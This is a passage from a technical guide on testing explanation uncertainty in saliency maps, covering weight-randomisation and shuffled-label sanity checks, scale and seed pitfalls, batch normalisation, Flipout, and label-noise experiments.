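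$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (E_{t,i} - \mu_i)(E_{t,j} - \mu_j),$$

which is the covariance of the two features' scores across the ensemble. The diagonal entries $C_{ii}$ are the variances $\sigma_i^2$. If each network's map adds up to that network's output, the entries of $C$ add up to $s^2$ exactly, because the variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances. In a linear model with the scores $w_i x_i$, a feature contributes to the uncertainty on its own only if it is present in the input and the networks disagree about its weight.

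The off-diagonal entries can change the picture completely, as two invented ensembles of two networks show.

| Maps of the two networks | Their predictions | Variance of each feature | Covariance | Variance of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 4 and 4 | 1 and 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (3, 3) and (1, 1) | 6 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 4 |

The two ensembles have identical uncertainty maps, but the networks in the first make the same prediction for different reasons, while those in the second make different predictions. A tester who looks only at $\sigma$ can't tell the ensembles apart, and would need $s^2$ or the full matrix.

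Bley and colleagues found that the diagonal explains a prediction's uncertainty rather well, even though it leaves out the off-diagonal entries. They trained ensembles of ten networks on each of seven regression datasets, removed features in order of their scores and tracked how fast $s^2$ fell. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of a network's output backwards through its layers. The average area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.269 for the diagonal alone and 0.284 when they also divided the off-diagonal entries among the features. A simple sensitivity analysis of $s^2$ scored 0.482. They suggest that interactions between features hold only close to the original input and become unreliable as features are removed.

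In another experiment, they trained five networks to classify faces as male or female, leaving out all pictures with eyeglasses. When the networks were given faces with glasses, the variance maps showed the glasses as a main source of uncertainty. This effect was much weaker after further training on the omitted pictures.

According to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026), the equivalence holds only if the explanation is linear in the prediction and its scores add up to the output. LRP and Integrated Gradients meet these conditions, but LIME and sampled versions of SHAP do not. The paper's variance maps for LIME barely kept the same ranking of features from one repetition to the next. For Integrated Gradients, though, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline, so the matrix adds up to the variance of that difference. This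 equals the variance of the prediction only if the networks all give the same output for the baseline. Scores from plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation don't generally add up to the output.

A doctor who takes a bright patch in the uncertainty map as doubt about the explanation will disregard the saliency map there. But if the patch shows which part of the scan makes the prediction uncertain, the doctor should look there first.

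## How to randomise weights layer by layer

The weight-randomisation test takes little compute because it needs no retraining. But the size of the new weights or the random seed can determine the result.

### The procedure

1. Choose the test inputs, the class to explain for each one, the measure of spread and the pass rule, and keep them fixed for the whole run.
2. Compute the maps of the trained networks. Record the test accuracy, the average standard deviation $\sigma$ and the average size of the mean map $\mu$.
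3. Copy the networks, and in each copy replace the parameters of the layer nearest the input with random values. Leave the other layers as trained.
4. Measure test accuracy again. In a regression task, measure the error and compare it with the error from always predicting the average training value.
5. Compute the maps again for the same inputs, with the same dropout masks or LIME seeds, and record the same quantities as in step 2.
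6. Randomise the next layer too, keeping the random values already in place, and repeat steps 4 and 5. Continue until no trained parameters remain.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with new random values, to see how much the results vary from draw to draw.

For an ensemble of ten four-layer networks and ten repetitions, this requires 410 maps per input, 10 from the trained networks and 400 from the randomised ones. Computing these maps takes little work compared with training the ten networks.

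The tester logs accuracy because replacing a layer's weights doesn't always destroy what the network learned. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer at a time, either to the values it had before training or to fresh ones drawn from the same distribution. In a network for handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 256 units, a fresh draw in any layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Restoring the old values did so only in the first layer, and the network kept working when a later layer was restored. Fresh draws are therefore the safer choice for randomising a layer.

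Residual networks (ResNets) have skip connections, which carry a signal around a block of layers and add it back afterwards. Zhang and colleagues found that many of these blocks could take even fresh random weights with little loss of accuracy. If accuracy hasn't fallen, there is no reason to expect $\sigma$ to rise, so a flat curve at that stage isn't evidence against the combination.

### Scale and seed

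An ensemble of linear models shows how much the random draw matters. Member $t$ computes $f_t(x) = w_t \cdot x$, so its gradient map is $w_t$. Suppose the trained members' weights for each feature vary around a common value with a standard deviation of 0.1. The tester then replaces all the weights.

| New weights | Explanation uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None (trained ensemble) | 0.1 |
| Separate draws for each member, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.5 |
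| Separate draws for each member, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One draw, shared by all members | 0 |

(These are the values for a large ensemble. A small one will scatter around them.)

All three replacements destroy everything the models learned, but only the first makes the ensemble pass.

It's easy to give ensemble members the same random draw by accident. A random-number generator that starts from the same seed produces the same numbers, and *Reset model weights*, a discussion on the PyTorch forum, recommends reusing a seed for people who want identical weights each time. Xplique's *Model Randomization Metric*, a ready-made version of the 2018 test, has a default seed of 42. That is harmless for a single network, but a tester who adapts such a tool and calls it once per ensemble member may give every member the same random weights. In a deep ensemble with input-first order, the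 members still differ in their remaining trained layers, so $\sigma$ reaches zero only at the last stage. If the saliency method has no randomness of its own, an exact zero there almost certainly means a seed error.

Scale matters even more in deep networks because its effect multiplies from layer to layer. A ReLU layer with $n$ inputs per unit and random weights of standard deviation $s$ changes the typical size of a signal by a factor of about

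$$s\sqrt{n/2}.$$

He initialisation, a common scheme, sets $s = \sqrt{2/n}$, which makes the factor 1. Adebayo and colleagues instead drew the weights of their small convolutional network with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each unit in its second layer has $5 \times 5 \times 32 = 800$ inputs, so the factor there is about 0.2. Gradients shrink similarly during backpropagation, but the factor depends on the number of outputs instead of inputs. Three layers with a factor of 0.2 would make the maps and their standard deviation 125 times smaller.

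This mattered little in 2018, because rank correlation ignores the overall scale of a map. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a uniform distribution and got the same results. But scale can affect the results of a test that tracks $\sigma$.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomised an Inception network from the output down with Xavier initialisation, another standard scheme. At each stage they measured infidelity, the squared error in using a map to predict how the output responds to changes in the input. For Integrated Gradients, the average over ten images started at 2.8 and fell to 0.06 after the first stage. Two stages later it was almost 13 million, and it then dropped to about 6,000 before ending at 1.4 million. They suggest that randomisation makes the network's function less smooth, and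 they note that the effect depends on the initialisation. Infidelity also depends on the scale of the outputs because it is a squared error, so some of the variation may simply reflect a change in their size.

Shuffling the trained weights among the positions in their layer is one way to randomise them while keeping their size. In the earlier linear ensemble, the trained weights for the three features are near 0.5, −1 and 2. If each member gets its own shuffle, each feature's weight is equally likely to be any of these values, and $\sigma$ rises from 0.1 to about 1.22, the standard deviation of the three numbers. If all members get the same shuffle, their weights move together and the average $\sigma$ stays at 0.1. Shuffling changes the layer very little if its trained weights are nearly equal.

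Shuffling doesn't fully preserve the size of the signals either, because training aligns weights with the inputs they receive. A unit with weights $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ responds to the input $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ with 4. Of the six ways to arrange these weights, one gives 4, one gives −4 and four give 0. So the tester still has to record the average size of $\mu$.

### Biases and normalisation layers

In a ReLU network, unlike in a linear model, biases affect the gradient because they help determine which units are active. A trained bias left among random weights can keep a unit inactive for almost every input. Suppose a unit has a trained bias of −3, and the new random weights give it a weighted sum with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The unit will become active only if that sum is more than six standard deviations above its mean. Biases should therefore be reset to their initial values, usually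 zero, together with the weights.

Batch normalisation needs more care. It rescales each signal $z$ to

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z - m}{\sqrt{v}} + \beta,$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the signal's mean and variance as recorded during training, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. (Software adds a tiny constant to $v$ to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose the recorded mean is 5 and the recorded standard deviation is 2, but with the new weights the signal has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the options are:

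| Treatment of $m$ and $v$ | Mean of $z'$ | Standard deviation of $z'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded values | −2.5 | 0.1 |
| Reset to 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Measure again with the new weights | 0 | 1 |

In the first case, almost nothing passes through the next ReLU. The gradient through this unit is zero. If the same happens across the layer, every map is blank and the combination fails. Adebayo and colleagues avoid this by resetting the batch-normalisation variables along with the weights and biases in each of their 17 stages.

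Measuring $m$ and $v$ again, by running training inputs through the randomised network, also removes the effect of the random weights' scale in any layer followed by batch normalisation. If the new weights are twice as large, $z$, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ all double, and $z'$ stays the same. The scale still matters in the output layer, which usually has no batch normalisation. The tester should also update $m$ and $v$ in the layers that keep their trained weights, because their inputs have changed.

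Software can determine these choices without the tester noticing. PyTorch layers usually have a reset_parameters function. The source code of Renate, a library for retraining networks, includes a warning that this function may also change batch-normalisation statistics. Renate's reset routine skips any layer that lacks the function and only logs a warning, so a custom layer could keep its trained weights to the end. A few lines of code can detect skipped layers by comparing all the parameters before and after each reset.

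### What to randomise for each uncertainty method

In an ensemble, every member gets its own random weights. MC dropout and MC DropConnect use a single network, so its weights are drawn once per repetition and the variation still comes from the masks. The tester should compute $\sigma$ across the masks within each randomised network, then average over repetitions. Pooling maps from different draws would add the variation between networks, as if the test had switched to an ensemble. For example, if the masks give a standard deviation of 0.1 within each random network, and the mean maps of different random networks vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, pooling gives $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.51$. This is about five times the standard deviation from the masks, and the increase comes entirely from differences between the random networks.

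This difference makes the test easier for ensembles to pass. In the linear model with trained weights near 1 and new weights drawn with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ensemble's uncertainty rises from 0.1 to 0.5. For dropout on the inputs at a rate of 0.5, $\sigma_i$ equals the size of the weight, as derived earlier, so on average it falls from 1 to 0.4. The ensemble therefore passes and dropout fails, even though both have lost the same information.

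With Flipout, the tester has to decide whether to randomise only the learned means of the weights or their learned spreads too. In a linear model, the gradient map is the sampled weight vector, so $\sigma_i$ is the learned spread of weight $i$. If training gives a weight a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.2, replacing the mean with a random number leaves $\sigma_i$ at 0.2, so the test can't detect that the learned mean is gone.

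Resetting the spread as well can lower the uncertainty. TensorFlow's *tfp.layers.default_mean_field_normal_fn* sets up such weights with random means, drawn with a standard deviation of 0.1, and spreads near 0.05. Resetting to these values would lower the uncertainty in the example from 0.2 to 0.05. TensorFlow's Flipout layer uses this function by default for its weights and gives its biases no spread. In the MindSpore library, the default starting spread is only about 0.007, so resetting to it would lower the same uncertainty almost thirtyfold.

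Trained spreads can also be much larger than 0.2. With a standard normal prior, a weight that the data hardly constrain can end up with a spread close to 1, and a reset to TensorFlow's values would cut that spread by a factor of about 20. But if the data constrain a weight tightly and training reduces its spread to 0.01, the same reset would increase the spread.

In Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye's housing-price experiment, Flipout's uncertainty fell as they randomised more layers, a result they call counterintuitive. One possible reason is that randomisation reset the learned spreads. Comparing the spreads before and after randomisation would test this conjecture.

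### When only the last layer is uncertain

There is another possible reason for those falling curves. The housing network has three hidden layers of eight units and a single output, and apart from the ensembles, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye applied the uncertainty methods only to its last layer. Write $h_j(x)$ for the output of unit $j$ in the last hidden layer, and suppose its weight in the final sum varies independently with spread $s_j$. The gradient map then has

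$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2 \left(\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\right)^2}.$$

The earlier layers affect $\sigma_i$ only through the size of the derivatives. In input-first order, the first three stages therefore measure whether the random layers amplify or shrink gradients.

A chain of four weights without ReLUs, $f(x) = v\,u_3u_2u_1x$, is enough to show the effect. The trained values are 1.5 for each $u$ and 1 for $v$. In the "last layer only" columns below, only $v$ varies, with a constant spread of 0.1. In the ensemble, each trained weight varies between members with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each new weight is drawn separately with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5.

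| Randomised weights | Last layer only, new weights of size 0.5 | Last layer only, new weights of size 3 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| $u_1$ | 0.11 | 0.68 | 1.1 |
| $u_1, u_2$ | 0.04 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| $u_1, u_2, u_3$ | 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.13 |
| All four | 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.06 |

The "last layer only" curves fall or rise purely because of scale. The coefficient of variation doesn't help either. It stays at 0.1 until the last stage because the standard deviation and the mean shrink or grow together.

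The ensemble's uncertainty doubles when the first layer is randomised, because the members no longer agree even on the sign of the influence. It then falls well below its starting level as the small weights are multiplied together. The test would therefore give a pass if it stopped after one layer but a fail if it continued to the end.

### Which end to start from

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) started at the output in their main experiments and tried the reverse order only in an appendix. Starting at the output is still common. *Xplique* does so by default and randomises only the top quarter of the layers, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the same order. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye start at the input, and there are good reasons for this.

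*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that output-first randomisation leaves much of a network's behaviour in place. After a few stages, the network consists of a trained lower part $\phi$ and a random upper part $g$, and its output is $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to some pixel, the output can't respond to it either, whatever $g$ is. An accurate map must therefore give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation. In an ensemble where this holds for every member, the pixel's $\sigma$ stays at zero until the tester randomises the lower layers.

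One experiment randomised all the weights above the twelfth layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, using five different seeds. In the resulting layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps, the surface of a lake and the grass of a golf course stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and the golf flagstick still stood out.

Regions with strong activations also tend to stay dominant. Suppose a unit receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, each large one is at least $K$ times any small one, and the unit's new weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. Binder and colleagues prove that when the large activations contribute a positive total, the chance that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

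$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right).$$

For $K = 5$, this is about 6% with equal numbers of small and large activations, and about 17% with nine small activations for every large one. The theorem concerns a single unit, but it fits the maps they observed for whole networks.

Skip connections preserve still more. Binder and colleagues randomised individual layers of ResNet-34 and compared its 1,000 class logits before and after. The two sets were clearly correlated. They describe the network approximately as

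$$f(x) \approx A(x; \theta_R) + B(x),$$

where $\theta_R$ are the randomised weights and $B$ is the part of the signal that bypasses them. When they randomised one layer close to the output, the part of the LRP map that came through the skip connection hardly changed, and it made up most of the map. In an ensemble of such networks, the disagreement that comes from $B$ is the same after randomisation as before, so $\sigma$ may barely move.

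Binder and colleagues suggest that input-first order could behave differently because it removes the strong activations, but they didn't test this. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) ran both orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to about 0.1%, the level expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, once they randomised one layer at either end. The maps changed faster in input-first order. Even Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected in output-first order, responded to the weights in input-first order.

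Hedström and colleagues found part of the reason by looking inside the networks. Randomising the first layer changed the explanations of both an intermediate layer and the output, while randomising the last layer changed only the output's explanations, and by less. This supports input-first order, although they measured how much single maps changed, not how much the maps' uncertainty rose. They also call for more experiments before others rely on this order.

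### Whether to expect a rise at every step

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye expect $\sigma$ to rise further with every randomised layer, which is harder to justify than expecting it to rise overall. In Hedström and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was already at chance after one layer, so randomising more layers could not measurably reduce it. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, the correlation between the original and randomised maps fell below 0.5 once the classification layer was random, and then levelled off. If most of the change happens at the first stage, $\sigma$ may well jump once and then stay flat. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye counted a constant but higher uncertainty as a pass for ensembles with LIME.

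Comparing the trained and fully random networks is therefore a better basis for the pass rule than the shape of the curve. Hedström and colleagues favour a similar comparison for single maps because it doesn't depend on the order in which layers are randomised. The stages in between are still useful for diagnosis. For example, if $\sigma$ and the average size of $\mu$ both drop sharply at the same layer, the new weights there are probably too small.

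The steepness of the curve's rise is a poor basis for ranking combinations, because larger random weights can make almost any curve steeper. Binder and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the 2018 test, which they would use only to check whether randomisation affects a method's maps.

### Recommended settings

For the main run, the most natural choice is to draw new weights from the network's initialisation distribution. A fully random ensemble is then equivalent to an untrained one, so the comparison shows whether training brought the members' maps closer together. A second run with separately shuffled weights shows whether the result holds when the weights keep their trained size. If the combination passes only one of the two runs, the verdict depends on the randomisation method, and reporting only the favourable run would be misleading.

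Each member needs its own seed in each repetition, and the tester should record the seeds. Ten repetitions, the number Kokhlikyan and colleagues used for each layer, seem a reasonable minimum. If the combination passes in six and fails in four, the result is unclear.

For Flipout, it is worth running the test twice, once randomising only the means and once also resetting the spreads, and reporting both results. The same choice arises for the Laplace approximation, because its Gaussian also has a mean and a spread. Where possible, the tester should apply dropout, DropConnect or Flipout to every layer before training. If only the last layer is uncertain, the earlier stages are informative only about the size of the gradients, whatever the seed or order.

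## How to run the shuffled-label test

The shuffled-label test requires training new networks, while the weight-randomisation test only overwrites the weights of existing ones. Training determines the size of the new weights, so the tester doesn't have to choose it. But the result depends heavily on whether the new networks memorise the shuffled labels.

### The procedure

1. Choose the test inputs, the class to explain for each one, the measure of spread, the pass rule and the rule for when training stops.
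2. Train the combination on the true labels. Record its training and test accuracy, the average $\sigma$ and the average size of $\mu$.
3. Permute the training labels, which means handing out the same labels again in random order. Every class keeps its number of examples. Leave the test labels alone.
4. Train the whole combination again from new starting weights, with the same architecture and settings. For an ensemble, this means every member. For dropout, DropConnect or Flipout, it means one new network with the random masks or weights active during training.
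5. Check that training accuracy is high and test accuracy is at the level of guessing. In a regression task, the training error should be small and the test error no better than from always predicting the average.
6. Compute the maps for the same inputs and classes as in step 2, and compare.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with new permutations.

For an ensemble of ten and five permutations, this requires 60 training runs, while the weight test needs only the first ten.

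Test accuracy shows whether the program has mistakenly shuffled the images together with their labels. If it has, every image keeps its original label and the new network is as accurate as the old one. Low training accuracy is a subtler problem, because the network may have learned almost nothing.

### Memorising the labels or predicting a constant

Large networks easily memorise random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% training accuracy with both true and random labels, but its test accuracy was 86% with true labels and 9.8% with random ones. On ImageNet, a full-sized Inception network learned 95% of more than a million random labels, even though nobody had tuned its settings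 for the task.

They also prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ features. They project the inputs onto a line, where each example has its own position, and place the kink of one ReLU just before each position. Each example along the line then activates one more unit than the example before it, and that unit's weight can be set to fit the example's label exactly. For CIFAR-10 this takes about 103,000 parameters. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye's housing network has 225, so it is very probably too small to memorise thousands of shuffled prices.

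Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, measured how wide a convolutional network has to be to memorise random labels. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the required width grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of examples, so ten times as many examples needed about 2.5 times the width.

A large network can still fail to memorise random labels. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, AlexNet memorised them without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but not with it.

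A network that can't memorise shuffled labels can do little better than output a constant, such as the class frequencies in classification or the average price in the housing task. A constant output has zero gradient everywhere, so the maps are nearly blank, $\sigma$ is tiny, and the combination fails.

A network that memorises shuffled labels has to give different outputs for similar inputs. If two photographs lie 0.1 apart and have the labels 0 and 1, the output must change at an average rate of 10 between them. With true labels, similar photographs usually share a label, so the output can stay flat. Memorising therefore tends to make gradients larger, and $\sigma$ can rise with them even if the networks' relative disagreement does not. Step 2 includes the average size of $\mu$ for this reason.

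Flipout is a special case, because its loss gives it no reason to memorise. A prior over networks assigns a probability to every possible labelling of the $n$ training images. With ten classes there are $10^n$ labellings, so the log probability of a random one is on average no higher than $-n\log 10$. The Flipout loss can't be lower than minus that log probability, so on average

$$L(\theta) \geq n \log 10.$$

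A network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has a data term of $n\log 10$ and incurs only a modest penalty for moving its output weights towards zero. If a Flipout network memorises the shuffled labels, the tester has probably reduced the weight of the penalty term, as many people do in practice, or applied Flipout to only some of the layers.

### What networks learn from shuffled labels

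Shuffling the labels removes less than replacing the weights does. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) found that the first layer still adapts to the images. They proved that, for normally distributed inputs, the first-layer weights come to vary along the same principal directions as the data. They observed nearly the same alignment in the filters of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. In some settings, after a correction for weight size, networks pretrained on random labels learned a later task faster than fresh ones. The saliency maps of a shuffled-label network can therefore still reflect patterns in the images, but not which patterns belong to which class.

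Networks trained on true labels also memorise. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports adding one layer to an image classifier trained on ImageNet's true labels, and training that layer to predict random labels. The layer got about 70% of them right, which it could not do on top of an untrained network. The shuffled-label test therefore compares a network that has both learned and memorised with one that has mostly memorised.

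Because of the factor $x - x'$, Integrated Gradients maps still show the shape of the input after label shuffling, as they do after weight randomisation. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that MNIST digits remained visible in the maps of a network trained on random labels, but the maps looked random without this factor. The factor matters less for explanation uncertainty, because it multiplies a pixel's standard deviation by the same amount before and after shuffling, so the ratio of the two standard deviations doesn't change.

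### One permutation for all members, or one each

Giving each ensemble member its own permutation makes the members disagree more, because they train on different labels. Suppose each member is a linear model with one feature, fitted by least squares, and the feature and label are both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Least squares has only one solution, so members that share their data get the same weight whatever their starting values.

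| Labels for 1,000 examples | Standard deviation of the weight across members |
|---|---|
| True labels | 0 |
| One permutation shared by all members | 0 |
| A separate permutation for each member | About 0.03 |

The members in the last row disagree because they were trained on different data, whereas the members of the true-label ensemble all share the same data. According to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), ordinary ensembles mainly capture the randomness of training, not the uncertainty from which dataset was drawn. Using a separate permutation for each member adds variation from the data to the shuffled-label ensemble only. It also makes the test easier for ensembles than for dropout, which uses one network and therefore one permutation.

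All members of an ensemble should therefore share one permutation. The tester computes $\sigma$ within each ensemble, then averages it over several permutations, just as the other test averages over repeated weight draws.

### When to stop training and which inputs to explain

Using the same number of epochs (passes through the training data) for both label sets often ends training on the shuffled labels too early. Attri and Guth fit the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy on $n$ examples with the formula $a + b/n$. With all 50,000 images, their fit gives about 12 epochs for true labels and 36 for random ones, and with 3,125 images it gives about 34 and 59. They ran each setting only once, so these figures are rough.

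Early stopping on validation loss is even worse. This common rule ends training when the loss on held-out examples stops improving. With fully shuffled labels, that loss cannot improve much, so training stops after a few epochs, when the network's output is still nearly constant.

It is better to train until the network reaches a set training accuracy, such as the 95% that Adebayo and colleagues required. But longer training can change the maps, because the usual classification loss tends to make weights grow. A useful control is to train a second set of networks on the true labels for as many epochs as the shuffled ones. If $\sigma$ rises just as much in this second set, the increase comes from the extra training.

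It also matters whether you explain training or test inputs. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same random labels for CIFAR-10, changing only the starting weights. On the training images, the networks' predictions diverged for a while and then agreed almost perfectly. On the test images, the networks became increasingly confident but disagreed more strongly. With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both sets.

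Test inputs are therefore the natural choice for the main comparison. Adebayo and colleagues used them, as did Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye. On training inputs, the shuffled-label networks may appear to agree with each other as closely as networks trained on the correct labels, and the result can also depend on whether training stopped during the temporary divergence.

Two networks can make the same predictions but have different saliency maps. The functions $x$ and $x + 0.1\sin(2\pi x)$ are equal at every whole number, but their slopes there are 1 and about 1.63. Similarly, two networks can fit the same training labels but have different gradients at the training images. Attri and Guth compared predictions, so we can only guess how far their result applies to saliency maps.

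### A regression with an exact answer

Bayesian linear regression is simple enough to work out what an ideal uncertainty method would do with shuffled labels. Let $y = w^\top x + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $s^2$, and give each weight a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. The gradient map of this model is just $w$. After training on inputs $X$, the covariance of the weights is

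$$\Sigma = \left(\frac{X^\top X}{s^2} + \frac{I}{\tau^2}\right)^{-1},$$

and explanation uncertainty is the square root of its diagonal. The labels don't appear anywhere in this formula. If $s^2$ is known, shuffling changes the average map and leaves $\sigma$ exactly as it was. The exact method fails the test.

In practice, people estimate $s^2$ from the errors that the model makes. Let $R^2$ be the share of the labels' variance that the features explain. With true labels and ample data, the estimated noise variance is close to $(1 - R^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)$. With shuffled labels the features explain nothing, so the estimate is close to $\mathrm{Var}(y)$. The standard deviation of each weight therefore grows by a factor of about

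$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - R^2}}.$$

This is 1.58 for $R^2 = 0.6$ but only 1.05 for $R^2 = 0.1$, which a tester could easily miss. The rise is smaller when the original labels are harder to predict, so even a method that works perfectly will show little increase on a noisy task.

With one feature, 1,000 examples and both variables scaled to a standard deviation of 1, an $R^2$ of 0.6 gives a weight of 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.02. After shuffling, the weight is near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The weight is slightly more uncertain than before, but its standard deviation is still small enough to indicate that the feature has almost no influence. With 100,000 examples, the standard deviation after shuffling would be 0.003.

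When labels are shuffled, the correct conclusion is that no feature matters, and a model with plenty of data can reach it with confidence. But passing the test requires explanations to become uncertain when there is nothing to learn. A memorising ensemble passes because its members fit the noise differently, so their explanations disagree. An ideal Bayesian model wouldn't fit the noise this way, so it could fail the test despite reaching the correct conclusion.

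### Shuffling only part of the labels

The tester picks a share $q$ of the examples at random, permutes the labels among them, and trains the model. Repeating this for several values of $q$, such as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, gives a dose-response curve. It helps to include the examples shuffled at each level in the next, so that the levels differ only in the added noise.

In the regression example with an estimated noise variance, shuffling a share $q$ shrinks the average weight to $1 - q$ times its original value. The explained share of the variance falls to $(1-q)^2R^2$. For $R^2 = 0.6$, relative to the model with true labels:

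| Share shuffled | Average weight | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.29 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.46 | 2.9 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.55 | 6.2 |
| 100% | About 0 | 1.58 | Very large |

About half of the rise in the standard deviation comes from shuffling the first quarter of the labels, so a curve that flattens early does not indicate a problem. The coefficient of variation grows mostly because the average weight approaches zero.

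A curve that rises and then falls suggests that the networks memorised the labels at low noise and moved towards a constant output at high noise. The training accuracy at each noise level will usually show whether this happened. Comparing only 0% and 100% noise could miss the rise.

With ten classes of equal size, a tenth of the shuffled examples get their old class back by chance, so shuffling 50% of the labels makes only 45% of all labels wrong.

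### Experiments on label noise and uncertainty

Experiments between 2024 and 2026 have measured how label noise changes the uncertainty of predictions. They don't include saliency maps, but they use the same uncertainty methods. Most use entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, to split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The entropy of the averaged prediction is higher if the networks disagree, and the difference, called mutual information, is the epistemic part. For example, the uncertainty is all aleatoric if two networks both give two classes 50% each, and all epistemic if each network is certain of a different class.

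De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, shuffled between 0 and 100% of the labels in steps of ten percentage points. They used ensembles of ten networks and 50 passes for dropout and DropConnect, and repeated most runs five times. They then correlated the epistemic estimate with the error rate across the noise levels:

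| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion MNIST | Wine chemistry | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.27 | 0.26 | −0.87 | 0.95 |
| MC DropConnect | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Flipout | 0.48 | −0.60 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Ensemble | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

The same method's uncertainty estimate can rise with label noise on one dataset and fall on another. On CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimate fell at 100% noise, as one would expect if the networks' outputs were close to constant, since identical flat predictions have no epistemic uncertainty. A correlation gives only the direction and regularity of a change, so even a value of 0.95 may reflect a small rise.

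De Jong and colleagues also estimated epistemic uncertainty from the variance of the logits across networks, which is closer to the $\sigma$ of a saliency map. This estimate had a correlation of at least 0.72 with the error rate for every method and dataset. However, they converted the variance into an entropy, which also rises when the average logits move closer together.

They regard these rises as a fault. Shuffled labels are noise in the data, so they think the aleatoric estimate should rise and the epistemic one should stay roughly constant, except perhaps at extreme noise. Valdenegro-Toro is an author of both this paper and the 2024 tests, in which explanation uncertainty is supposed to rise. The two positions are compatible only if explanation uncertainty rises because the explanations have become wrong, as the tests assume, and not just because the labels are noisier.

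Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose withholding an explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high, and showing the user a similar example with a different label when only aleatoric uncertainty is high. If label noise inflates the epistemic estimate, their procedure will withhold explanations that more data could not improve.

The largest rises come from Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*. They simulated DNA sequences to which one of six proteins binds, and swapped the labels of two proteins for half of their sequences. They then compared the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities with that of networks trained on clean labels. Converted from their logarithmic scale, the typical increases were:

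| Method | Two swapped classes | Four untouched classes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network trained with Flipout | 90-fold | 9-fold |
| MC dropout | 74-fold | 3-fold |
| Ensemble of ten | 28-fold | 12-fold |

Part of this comes from using probabilities. A probability with an average of 0.999 can't have a standard deviation above 0.032, while one with an average of 0.5 can reach 0.5. The clean networks were probably close to certain on many sequences, so their standard deviations had a lot of room to grow. Mutual information also rose for the swapped classes, and Saran and colleagues think the networks were fitting the wrong labels. They add that a rise in the standard deviation is not in itself the right response to this kind of noise.

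In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) found that random labels changed epistemic uncertainty proportionally much less than aleatoric uncertainty in networks that were Bayesian throughout. They randomised the labels of between 10 and 50% of the examples in Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, then divided the relative change in epistemic uncertainty by the relative change in aleatoric uncertainty. For mutual information, the absolute value of this ratio was at most 0.04 with their main model, which uses a simplified (low-rank) distribution over the weights. On Fashion MNIST, the ratio reached 0.11 with a full-rank distribution and 0.10 with MC dropout. It was between 0.74 and 1.83 on CIFAR-10 when they froze a pretrained network and trained only a low-rank Bayesian last part.

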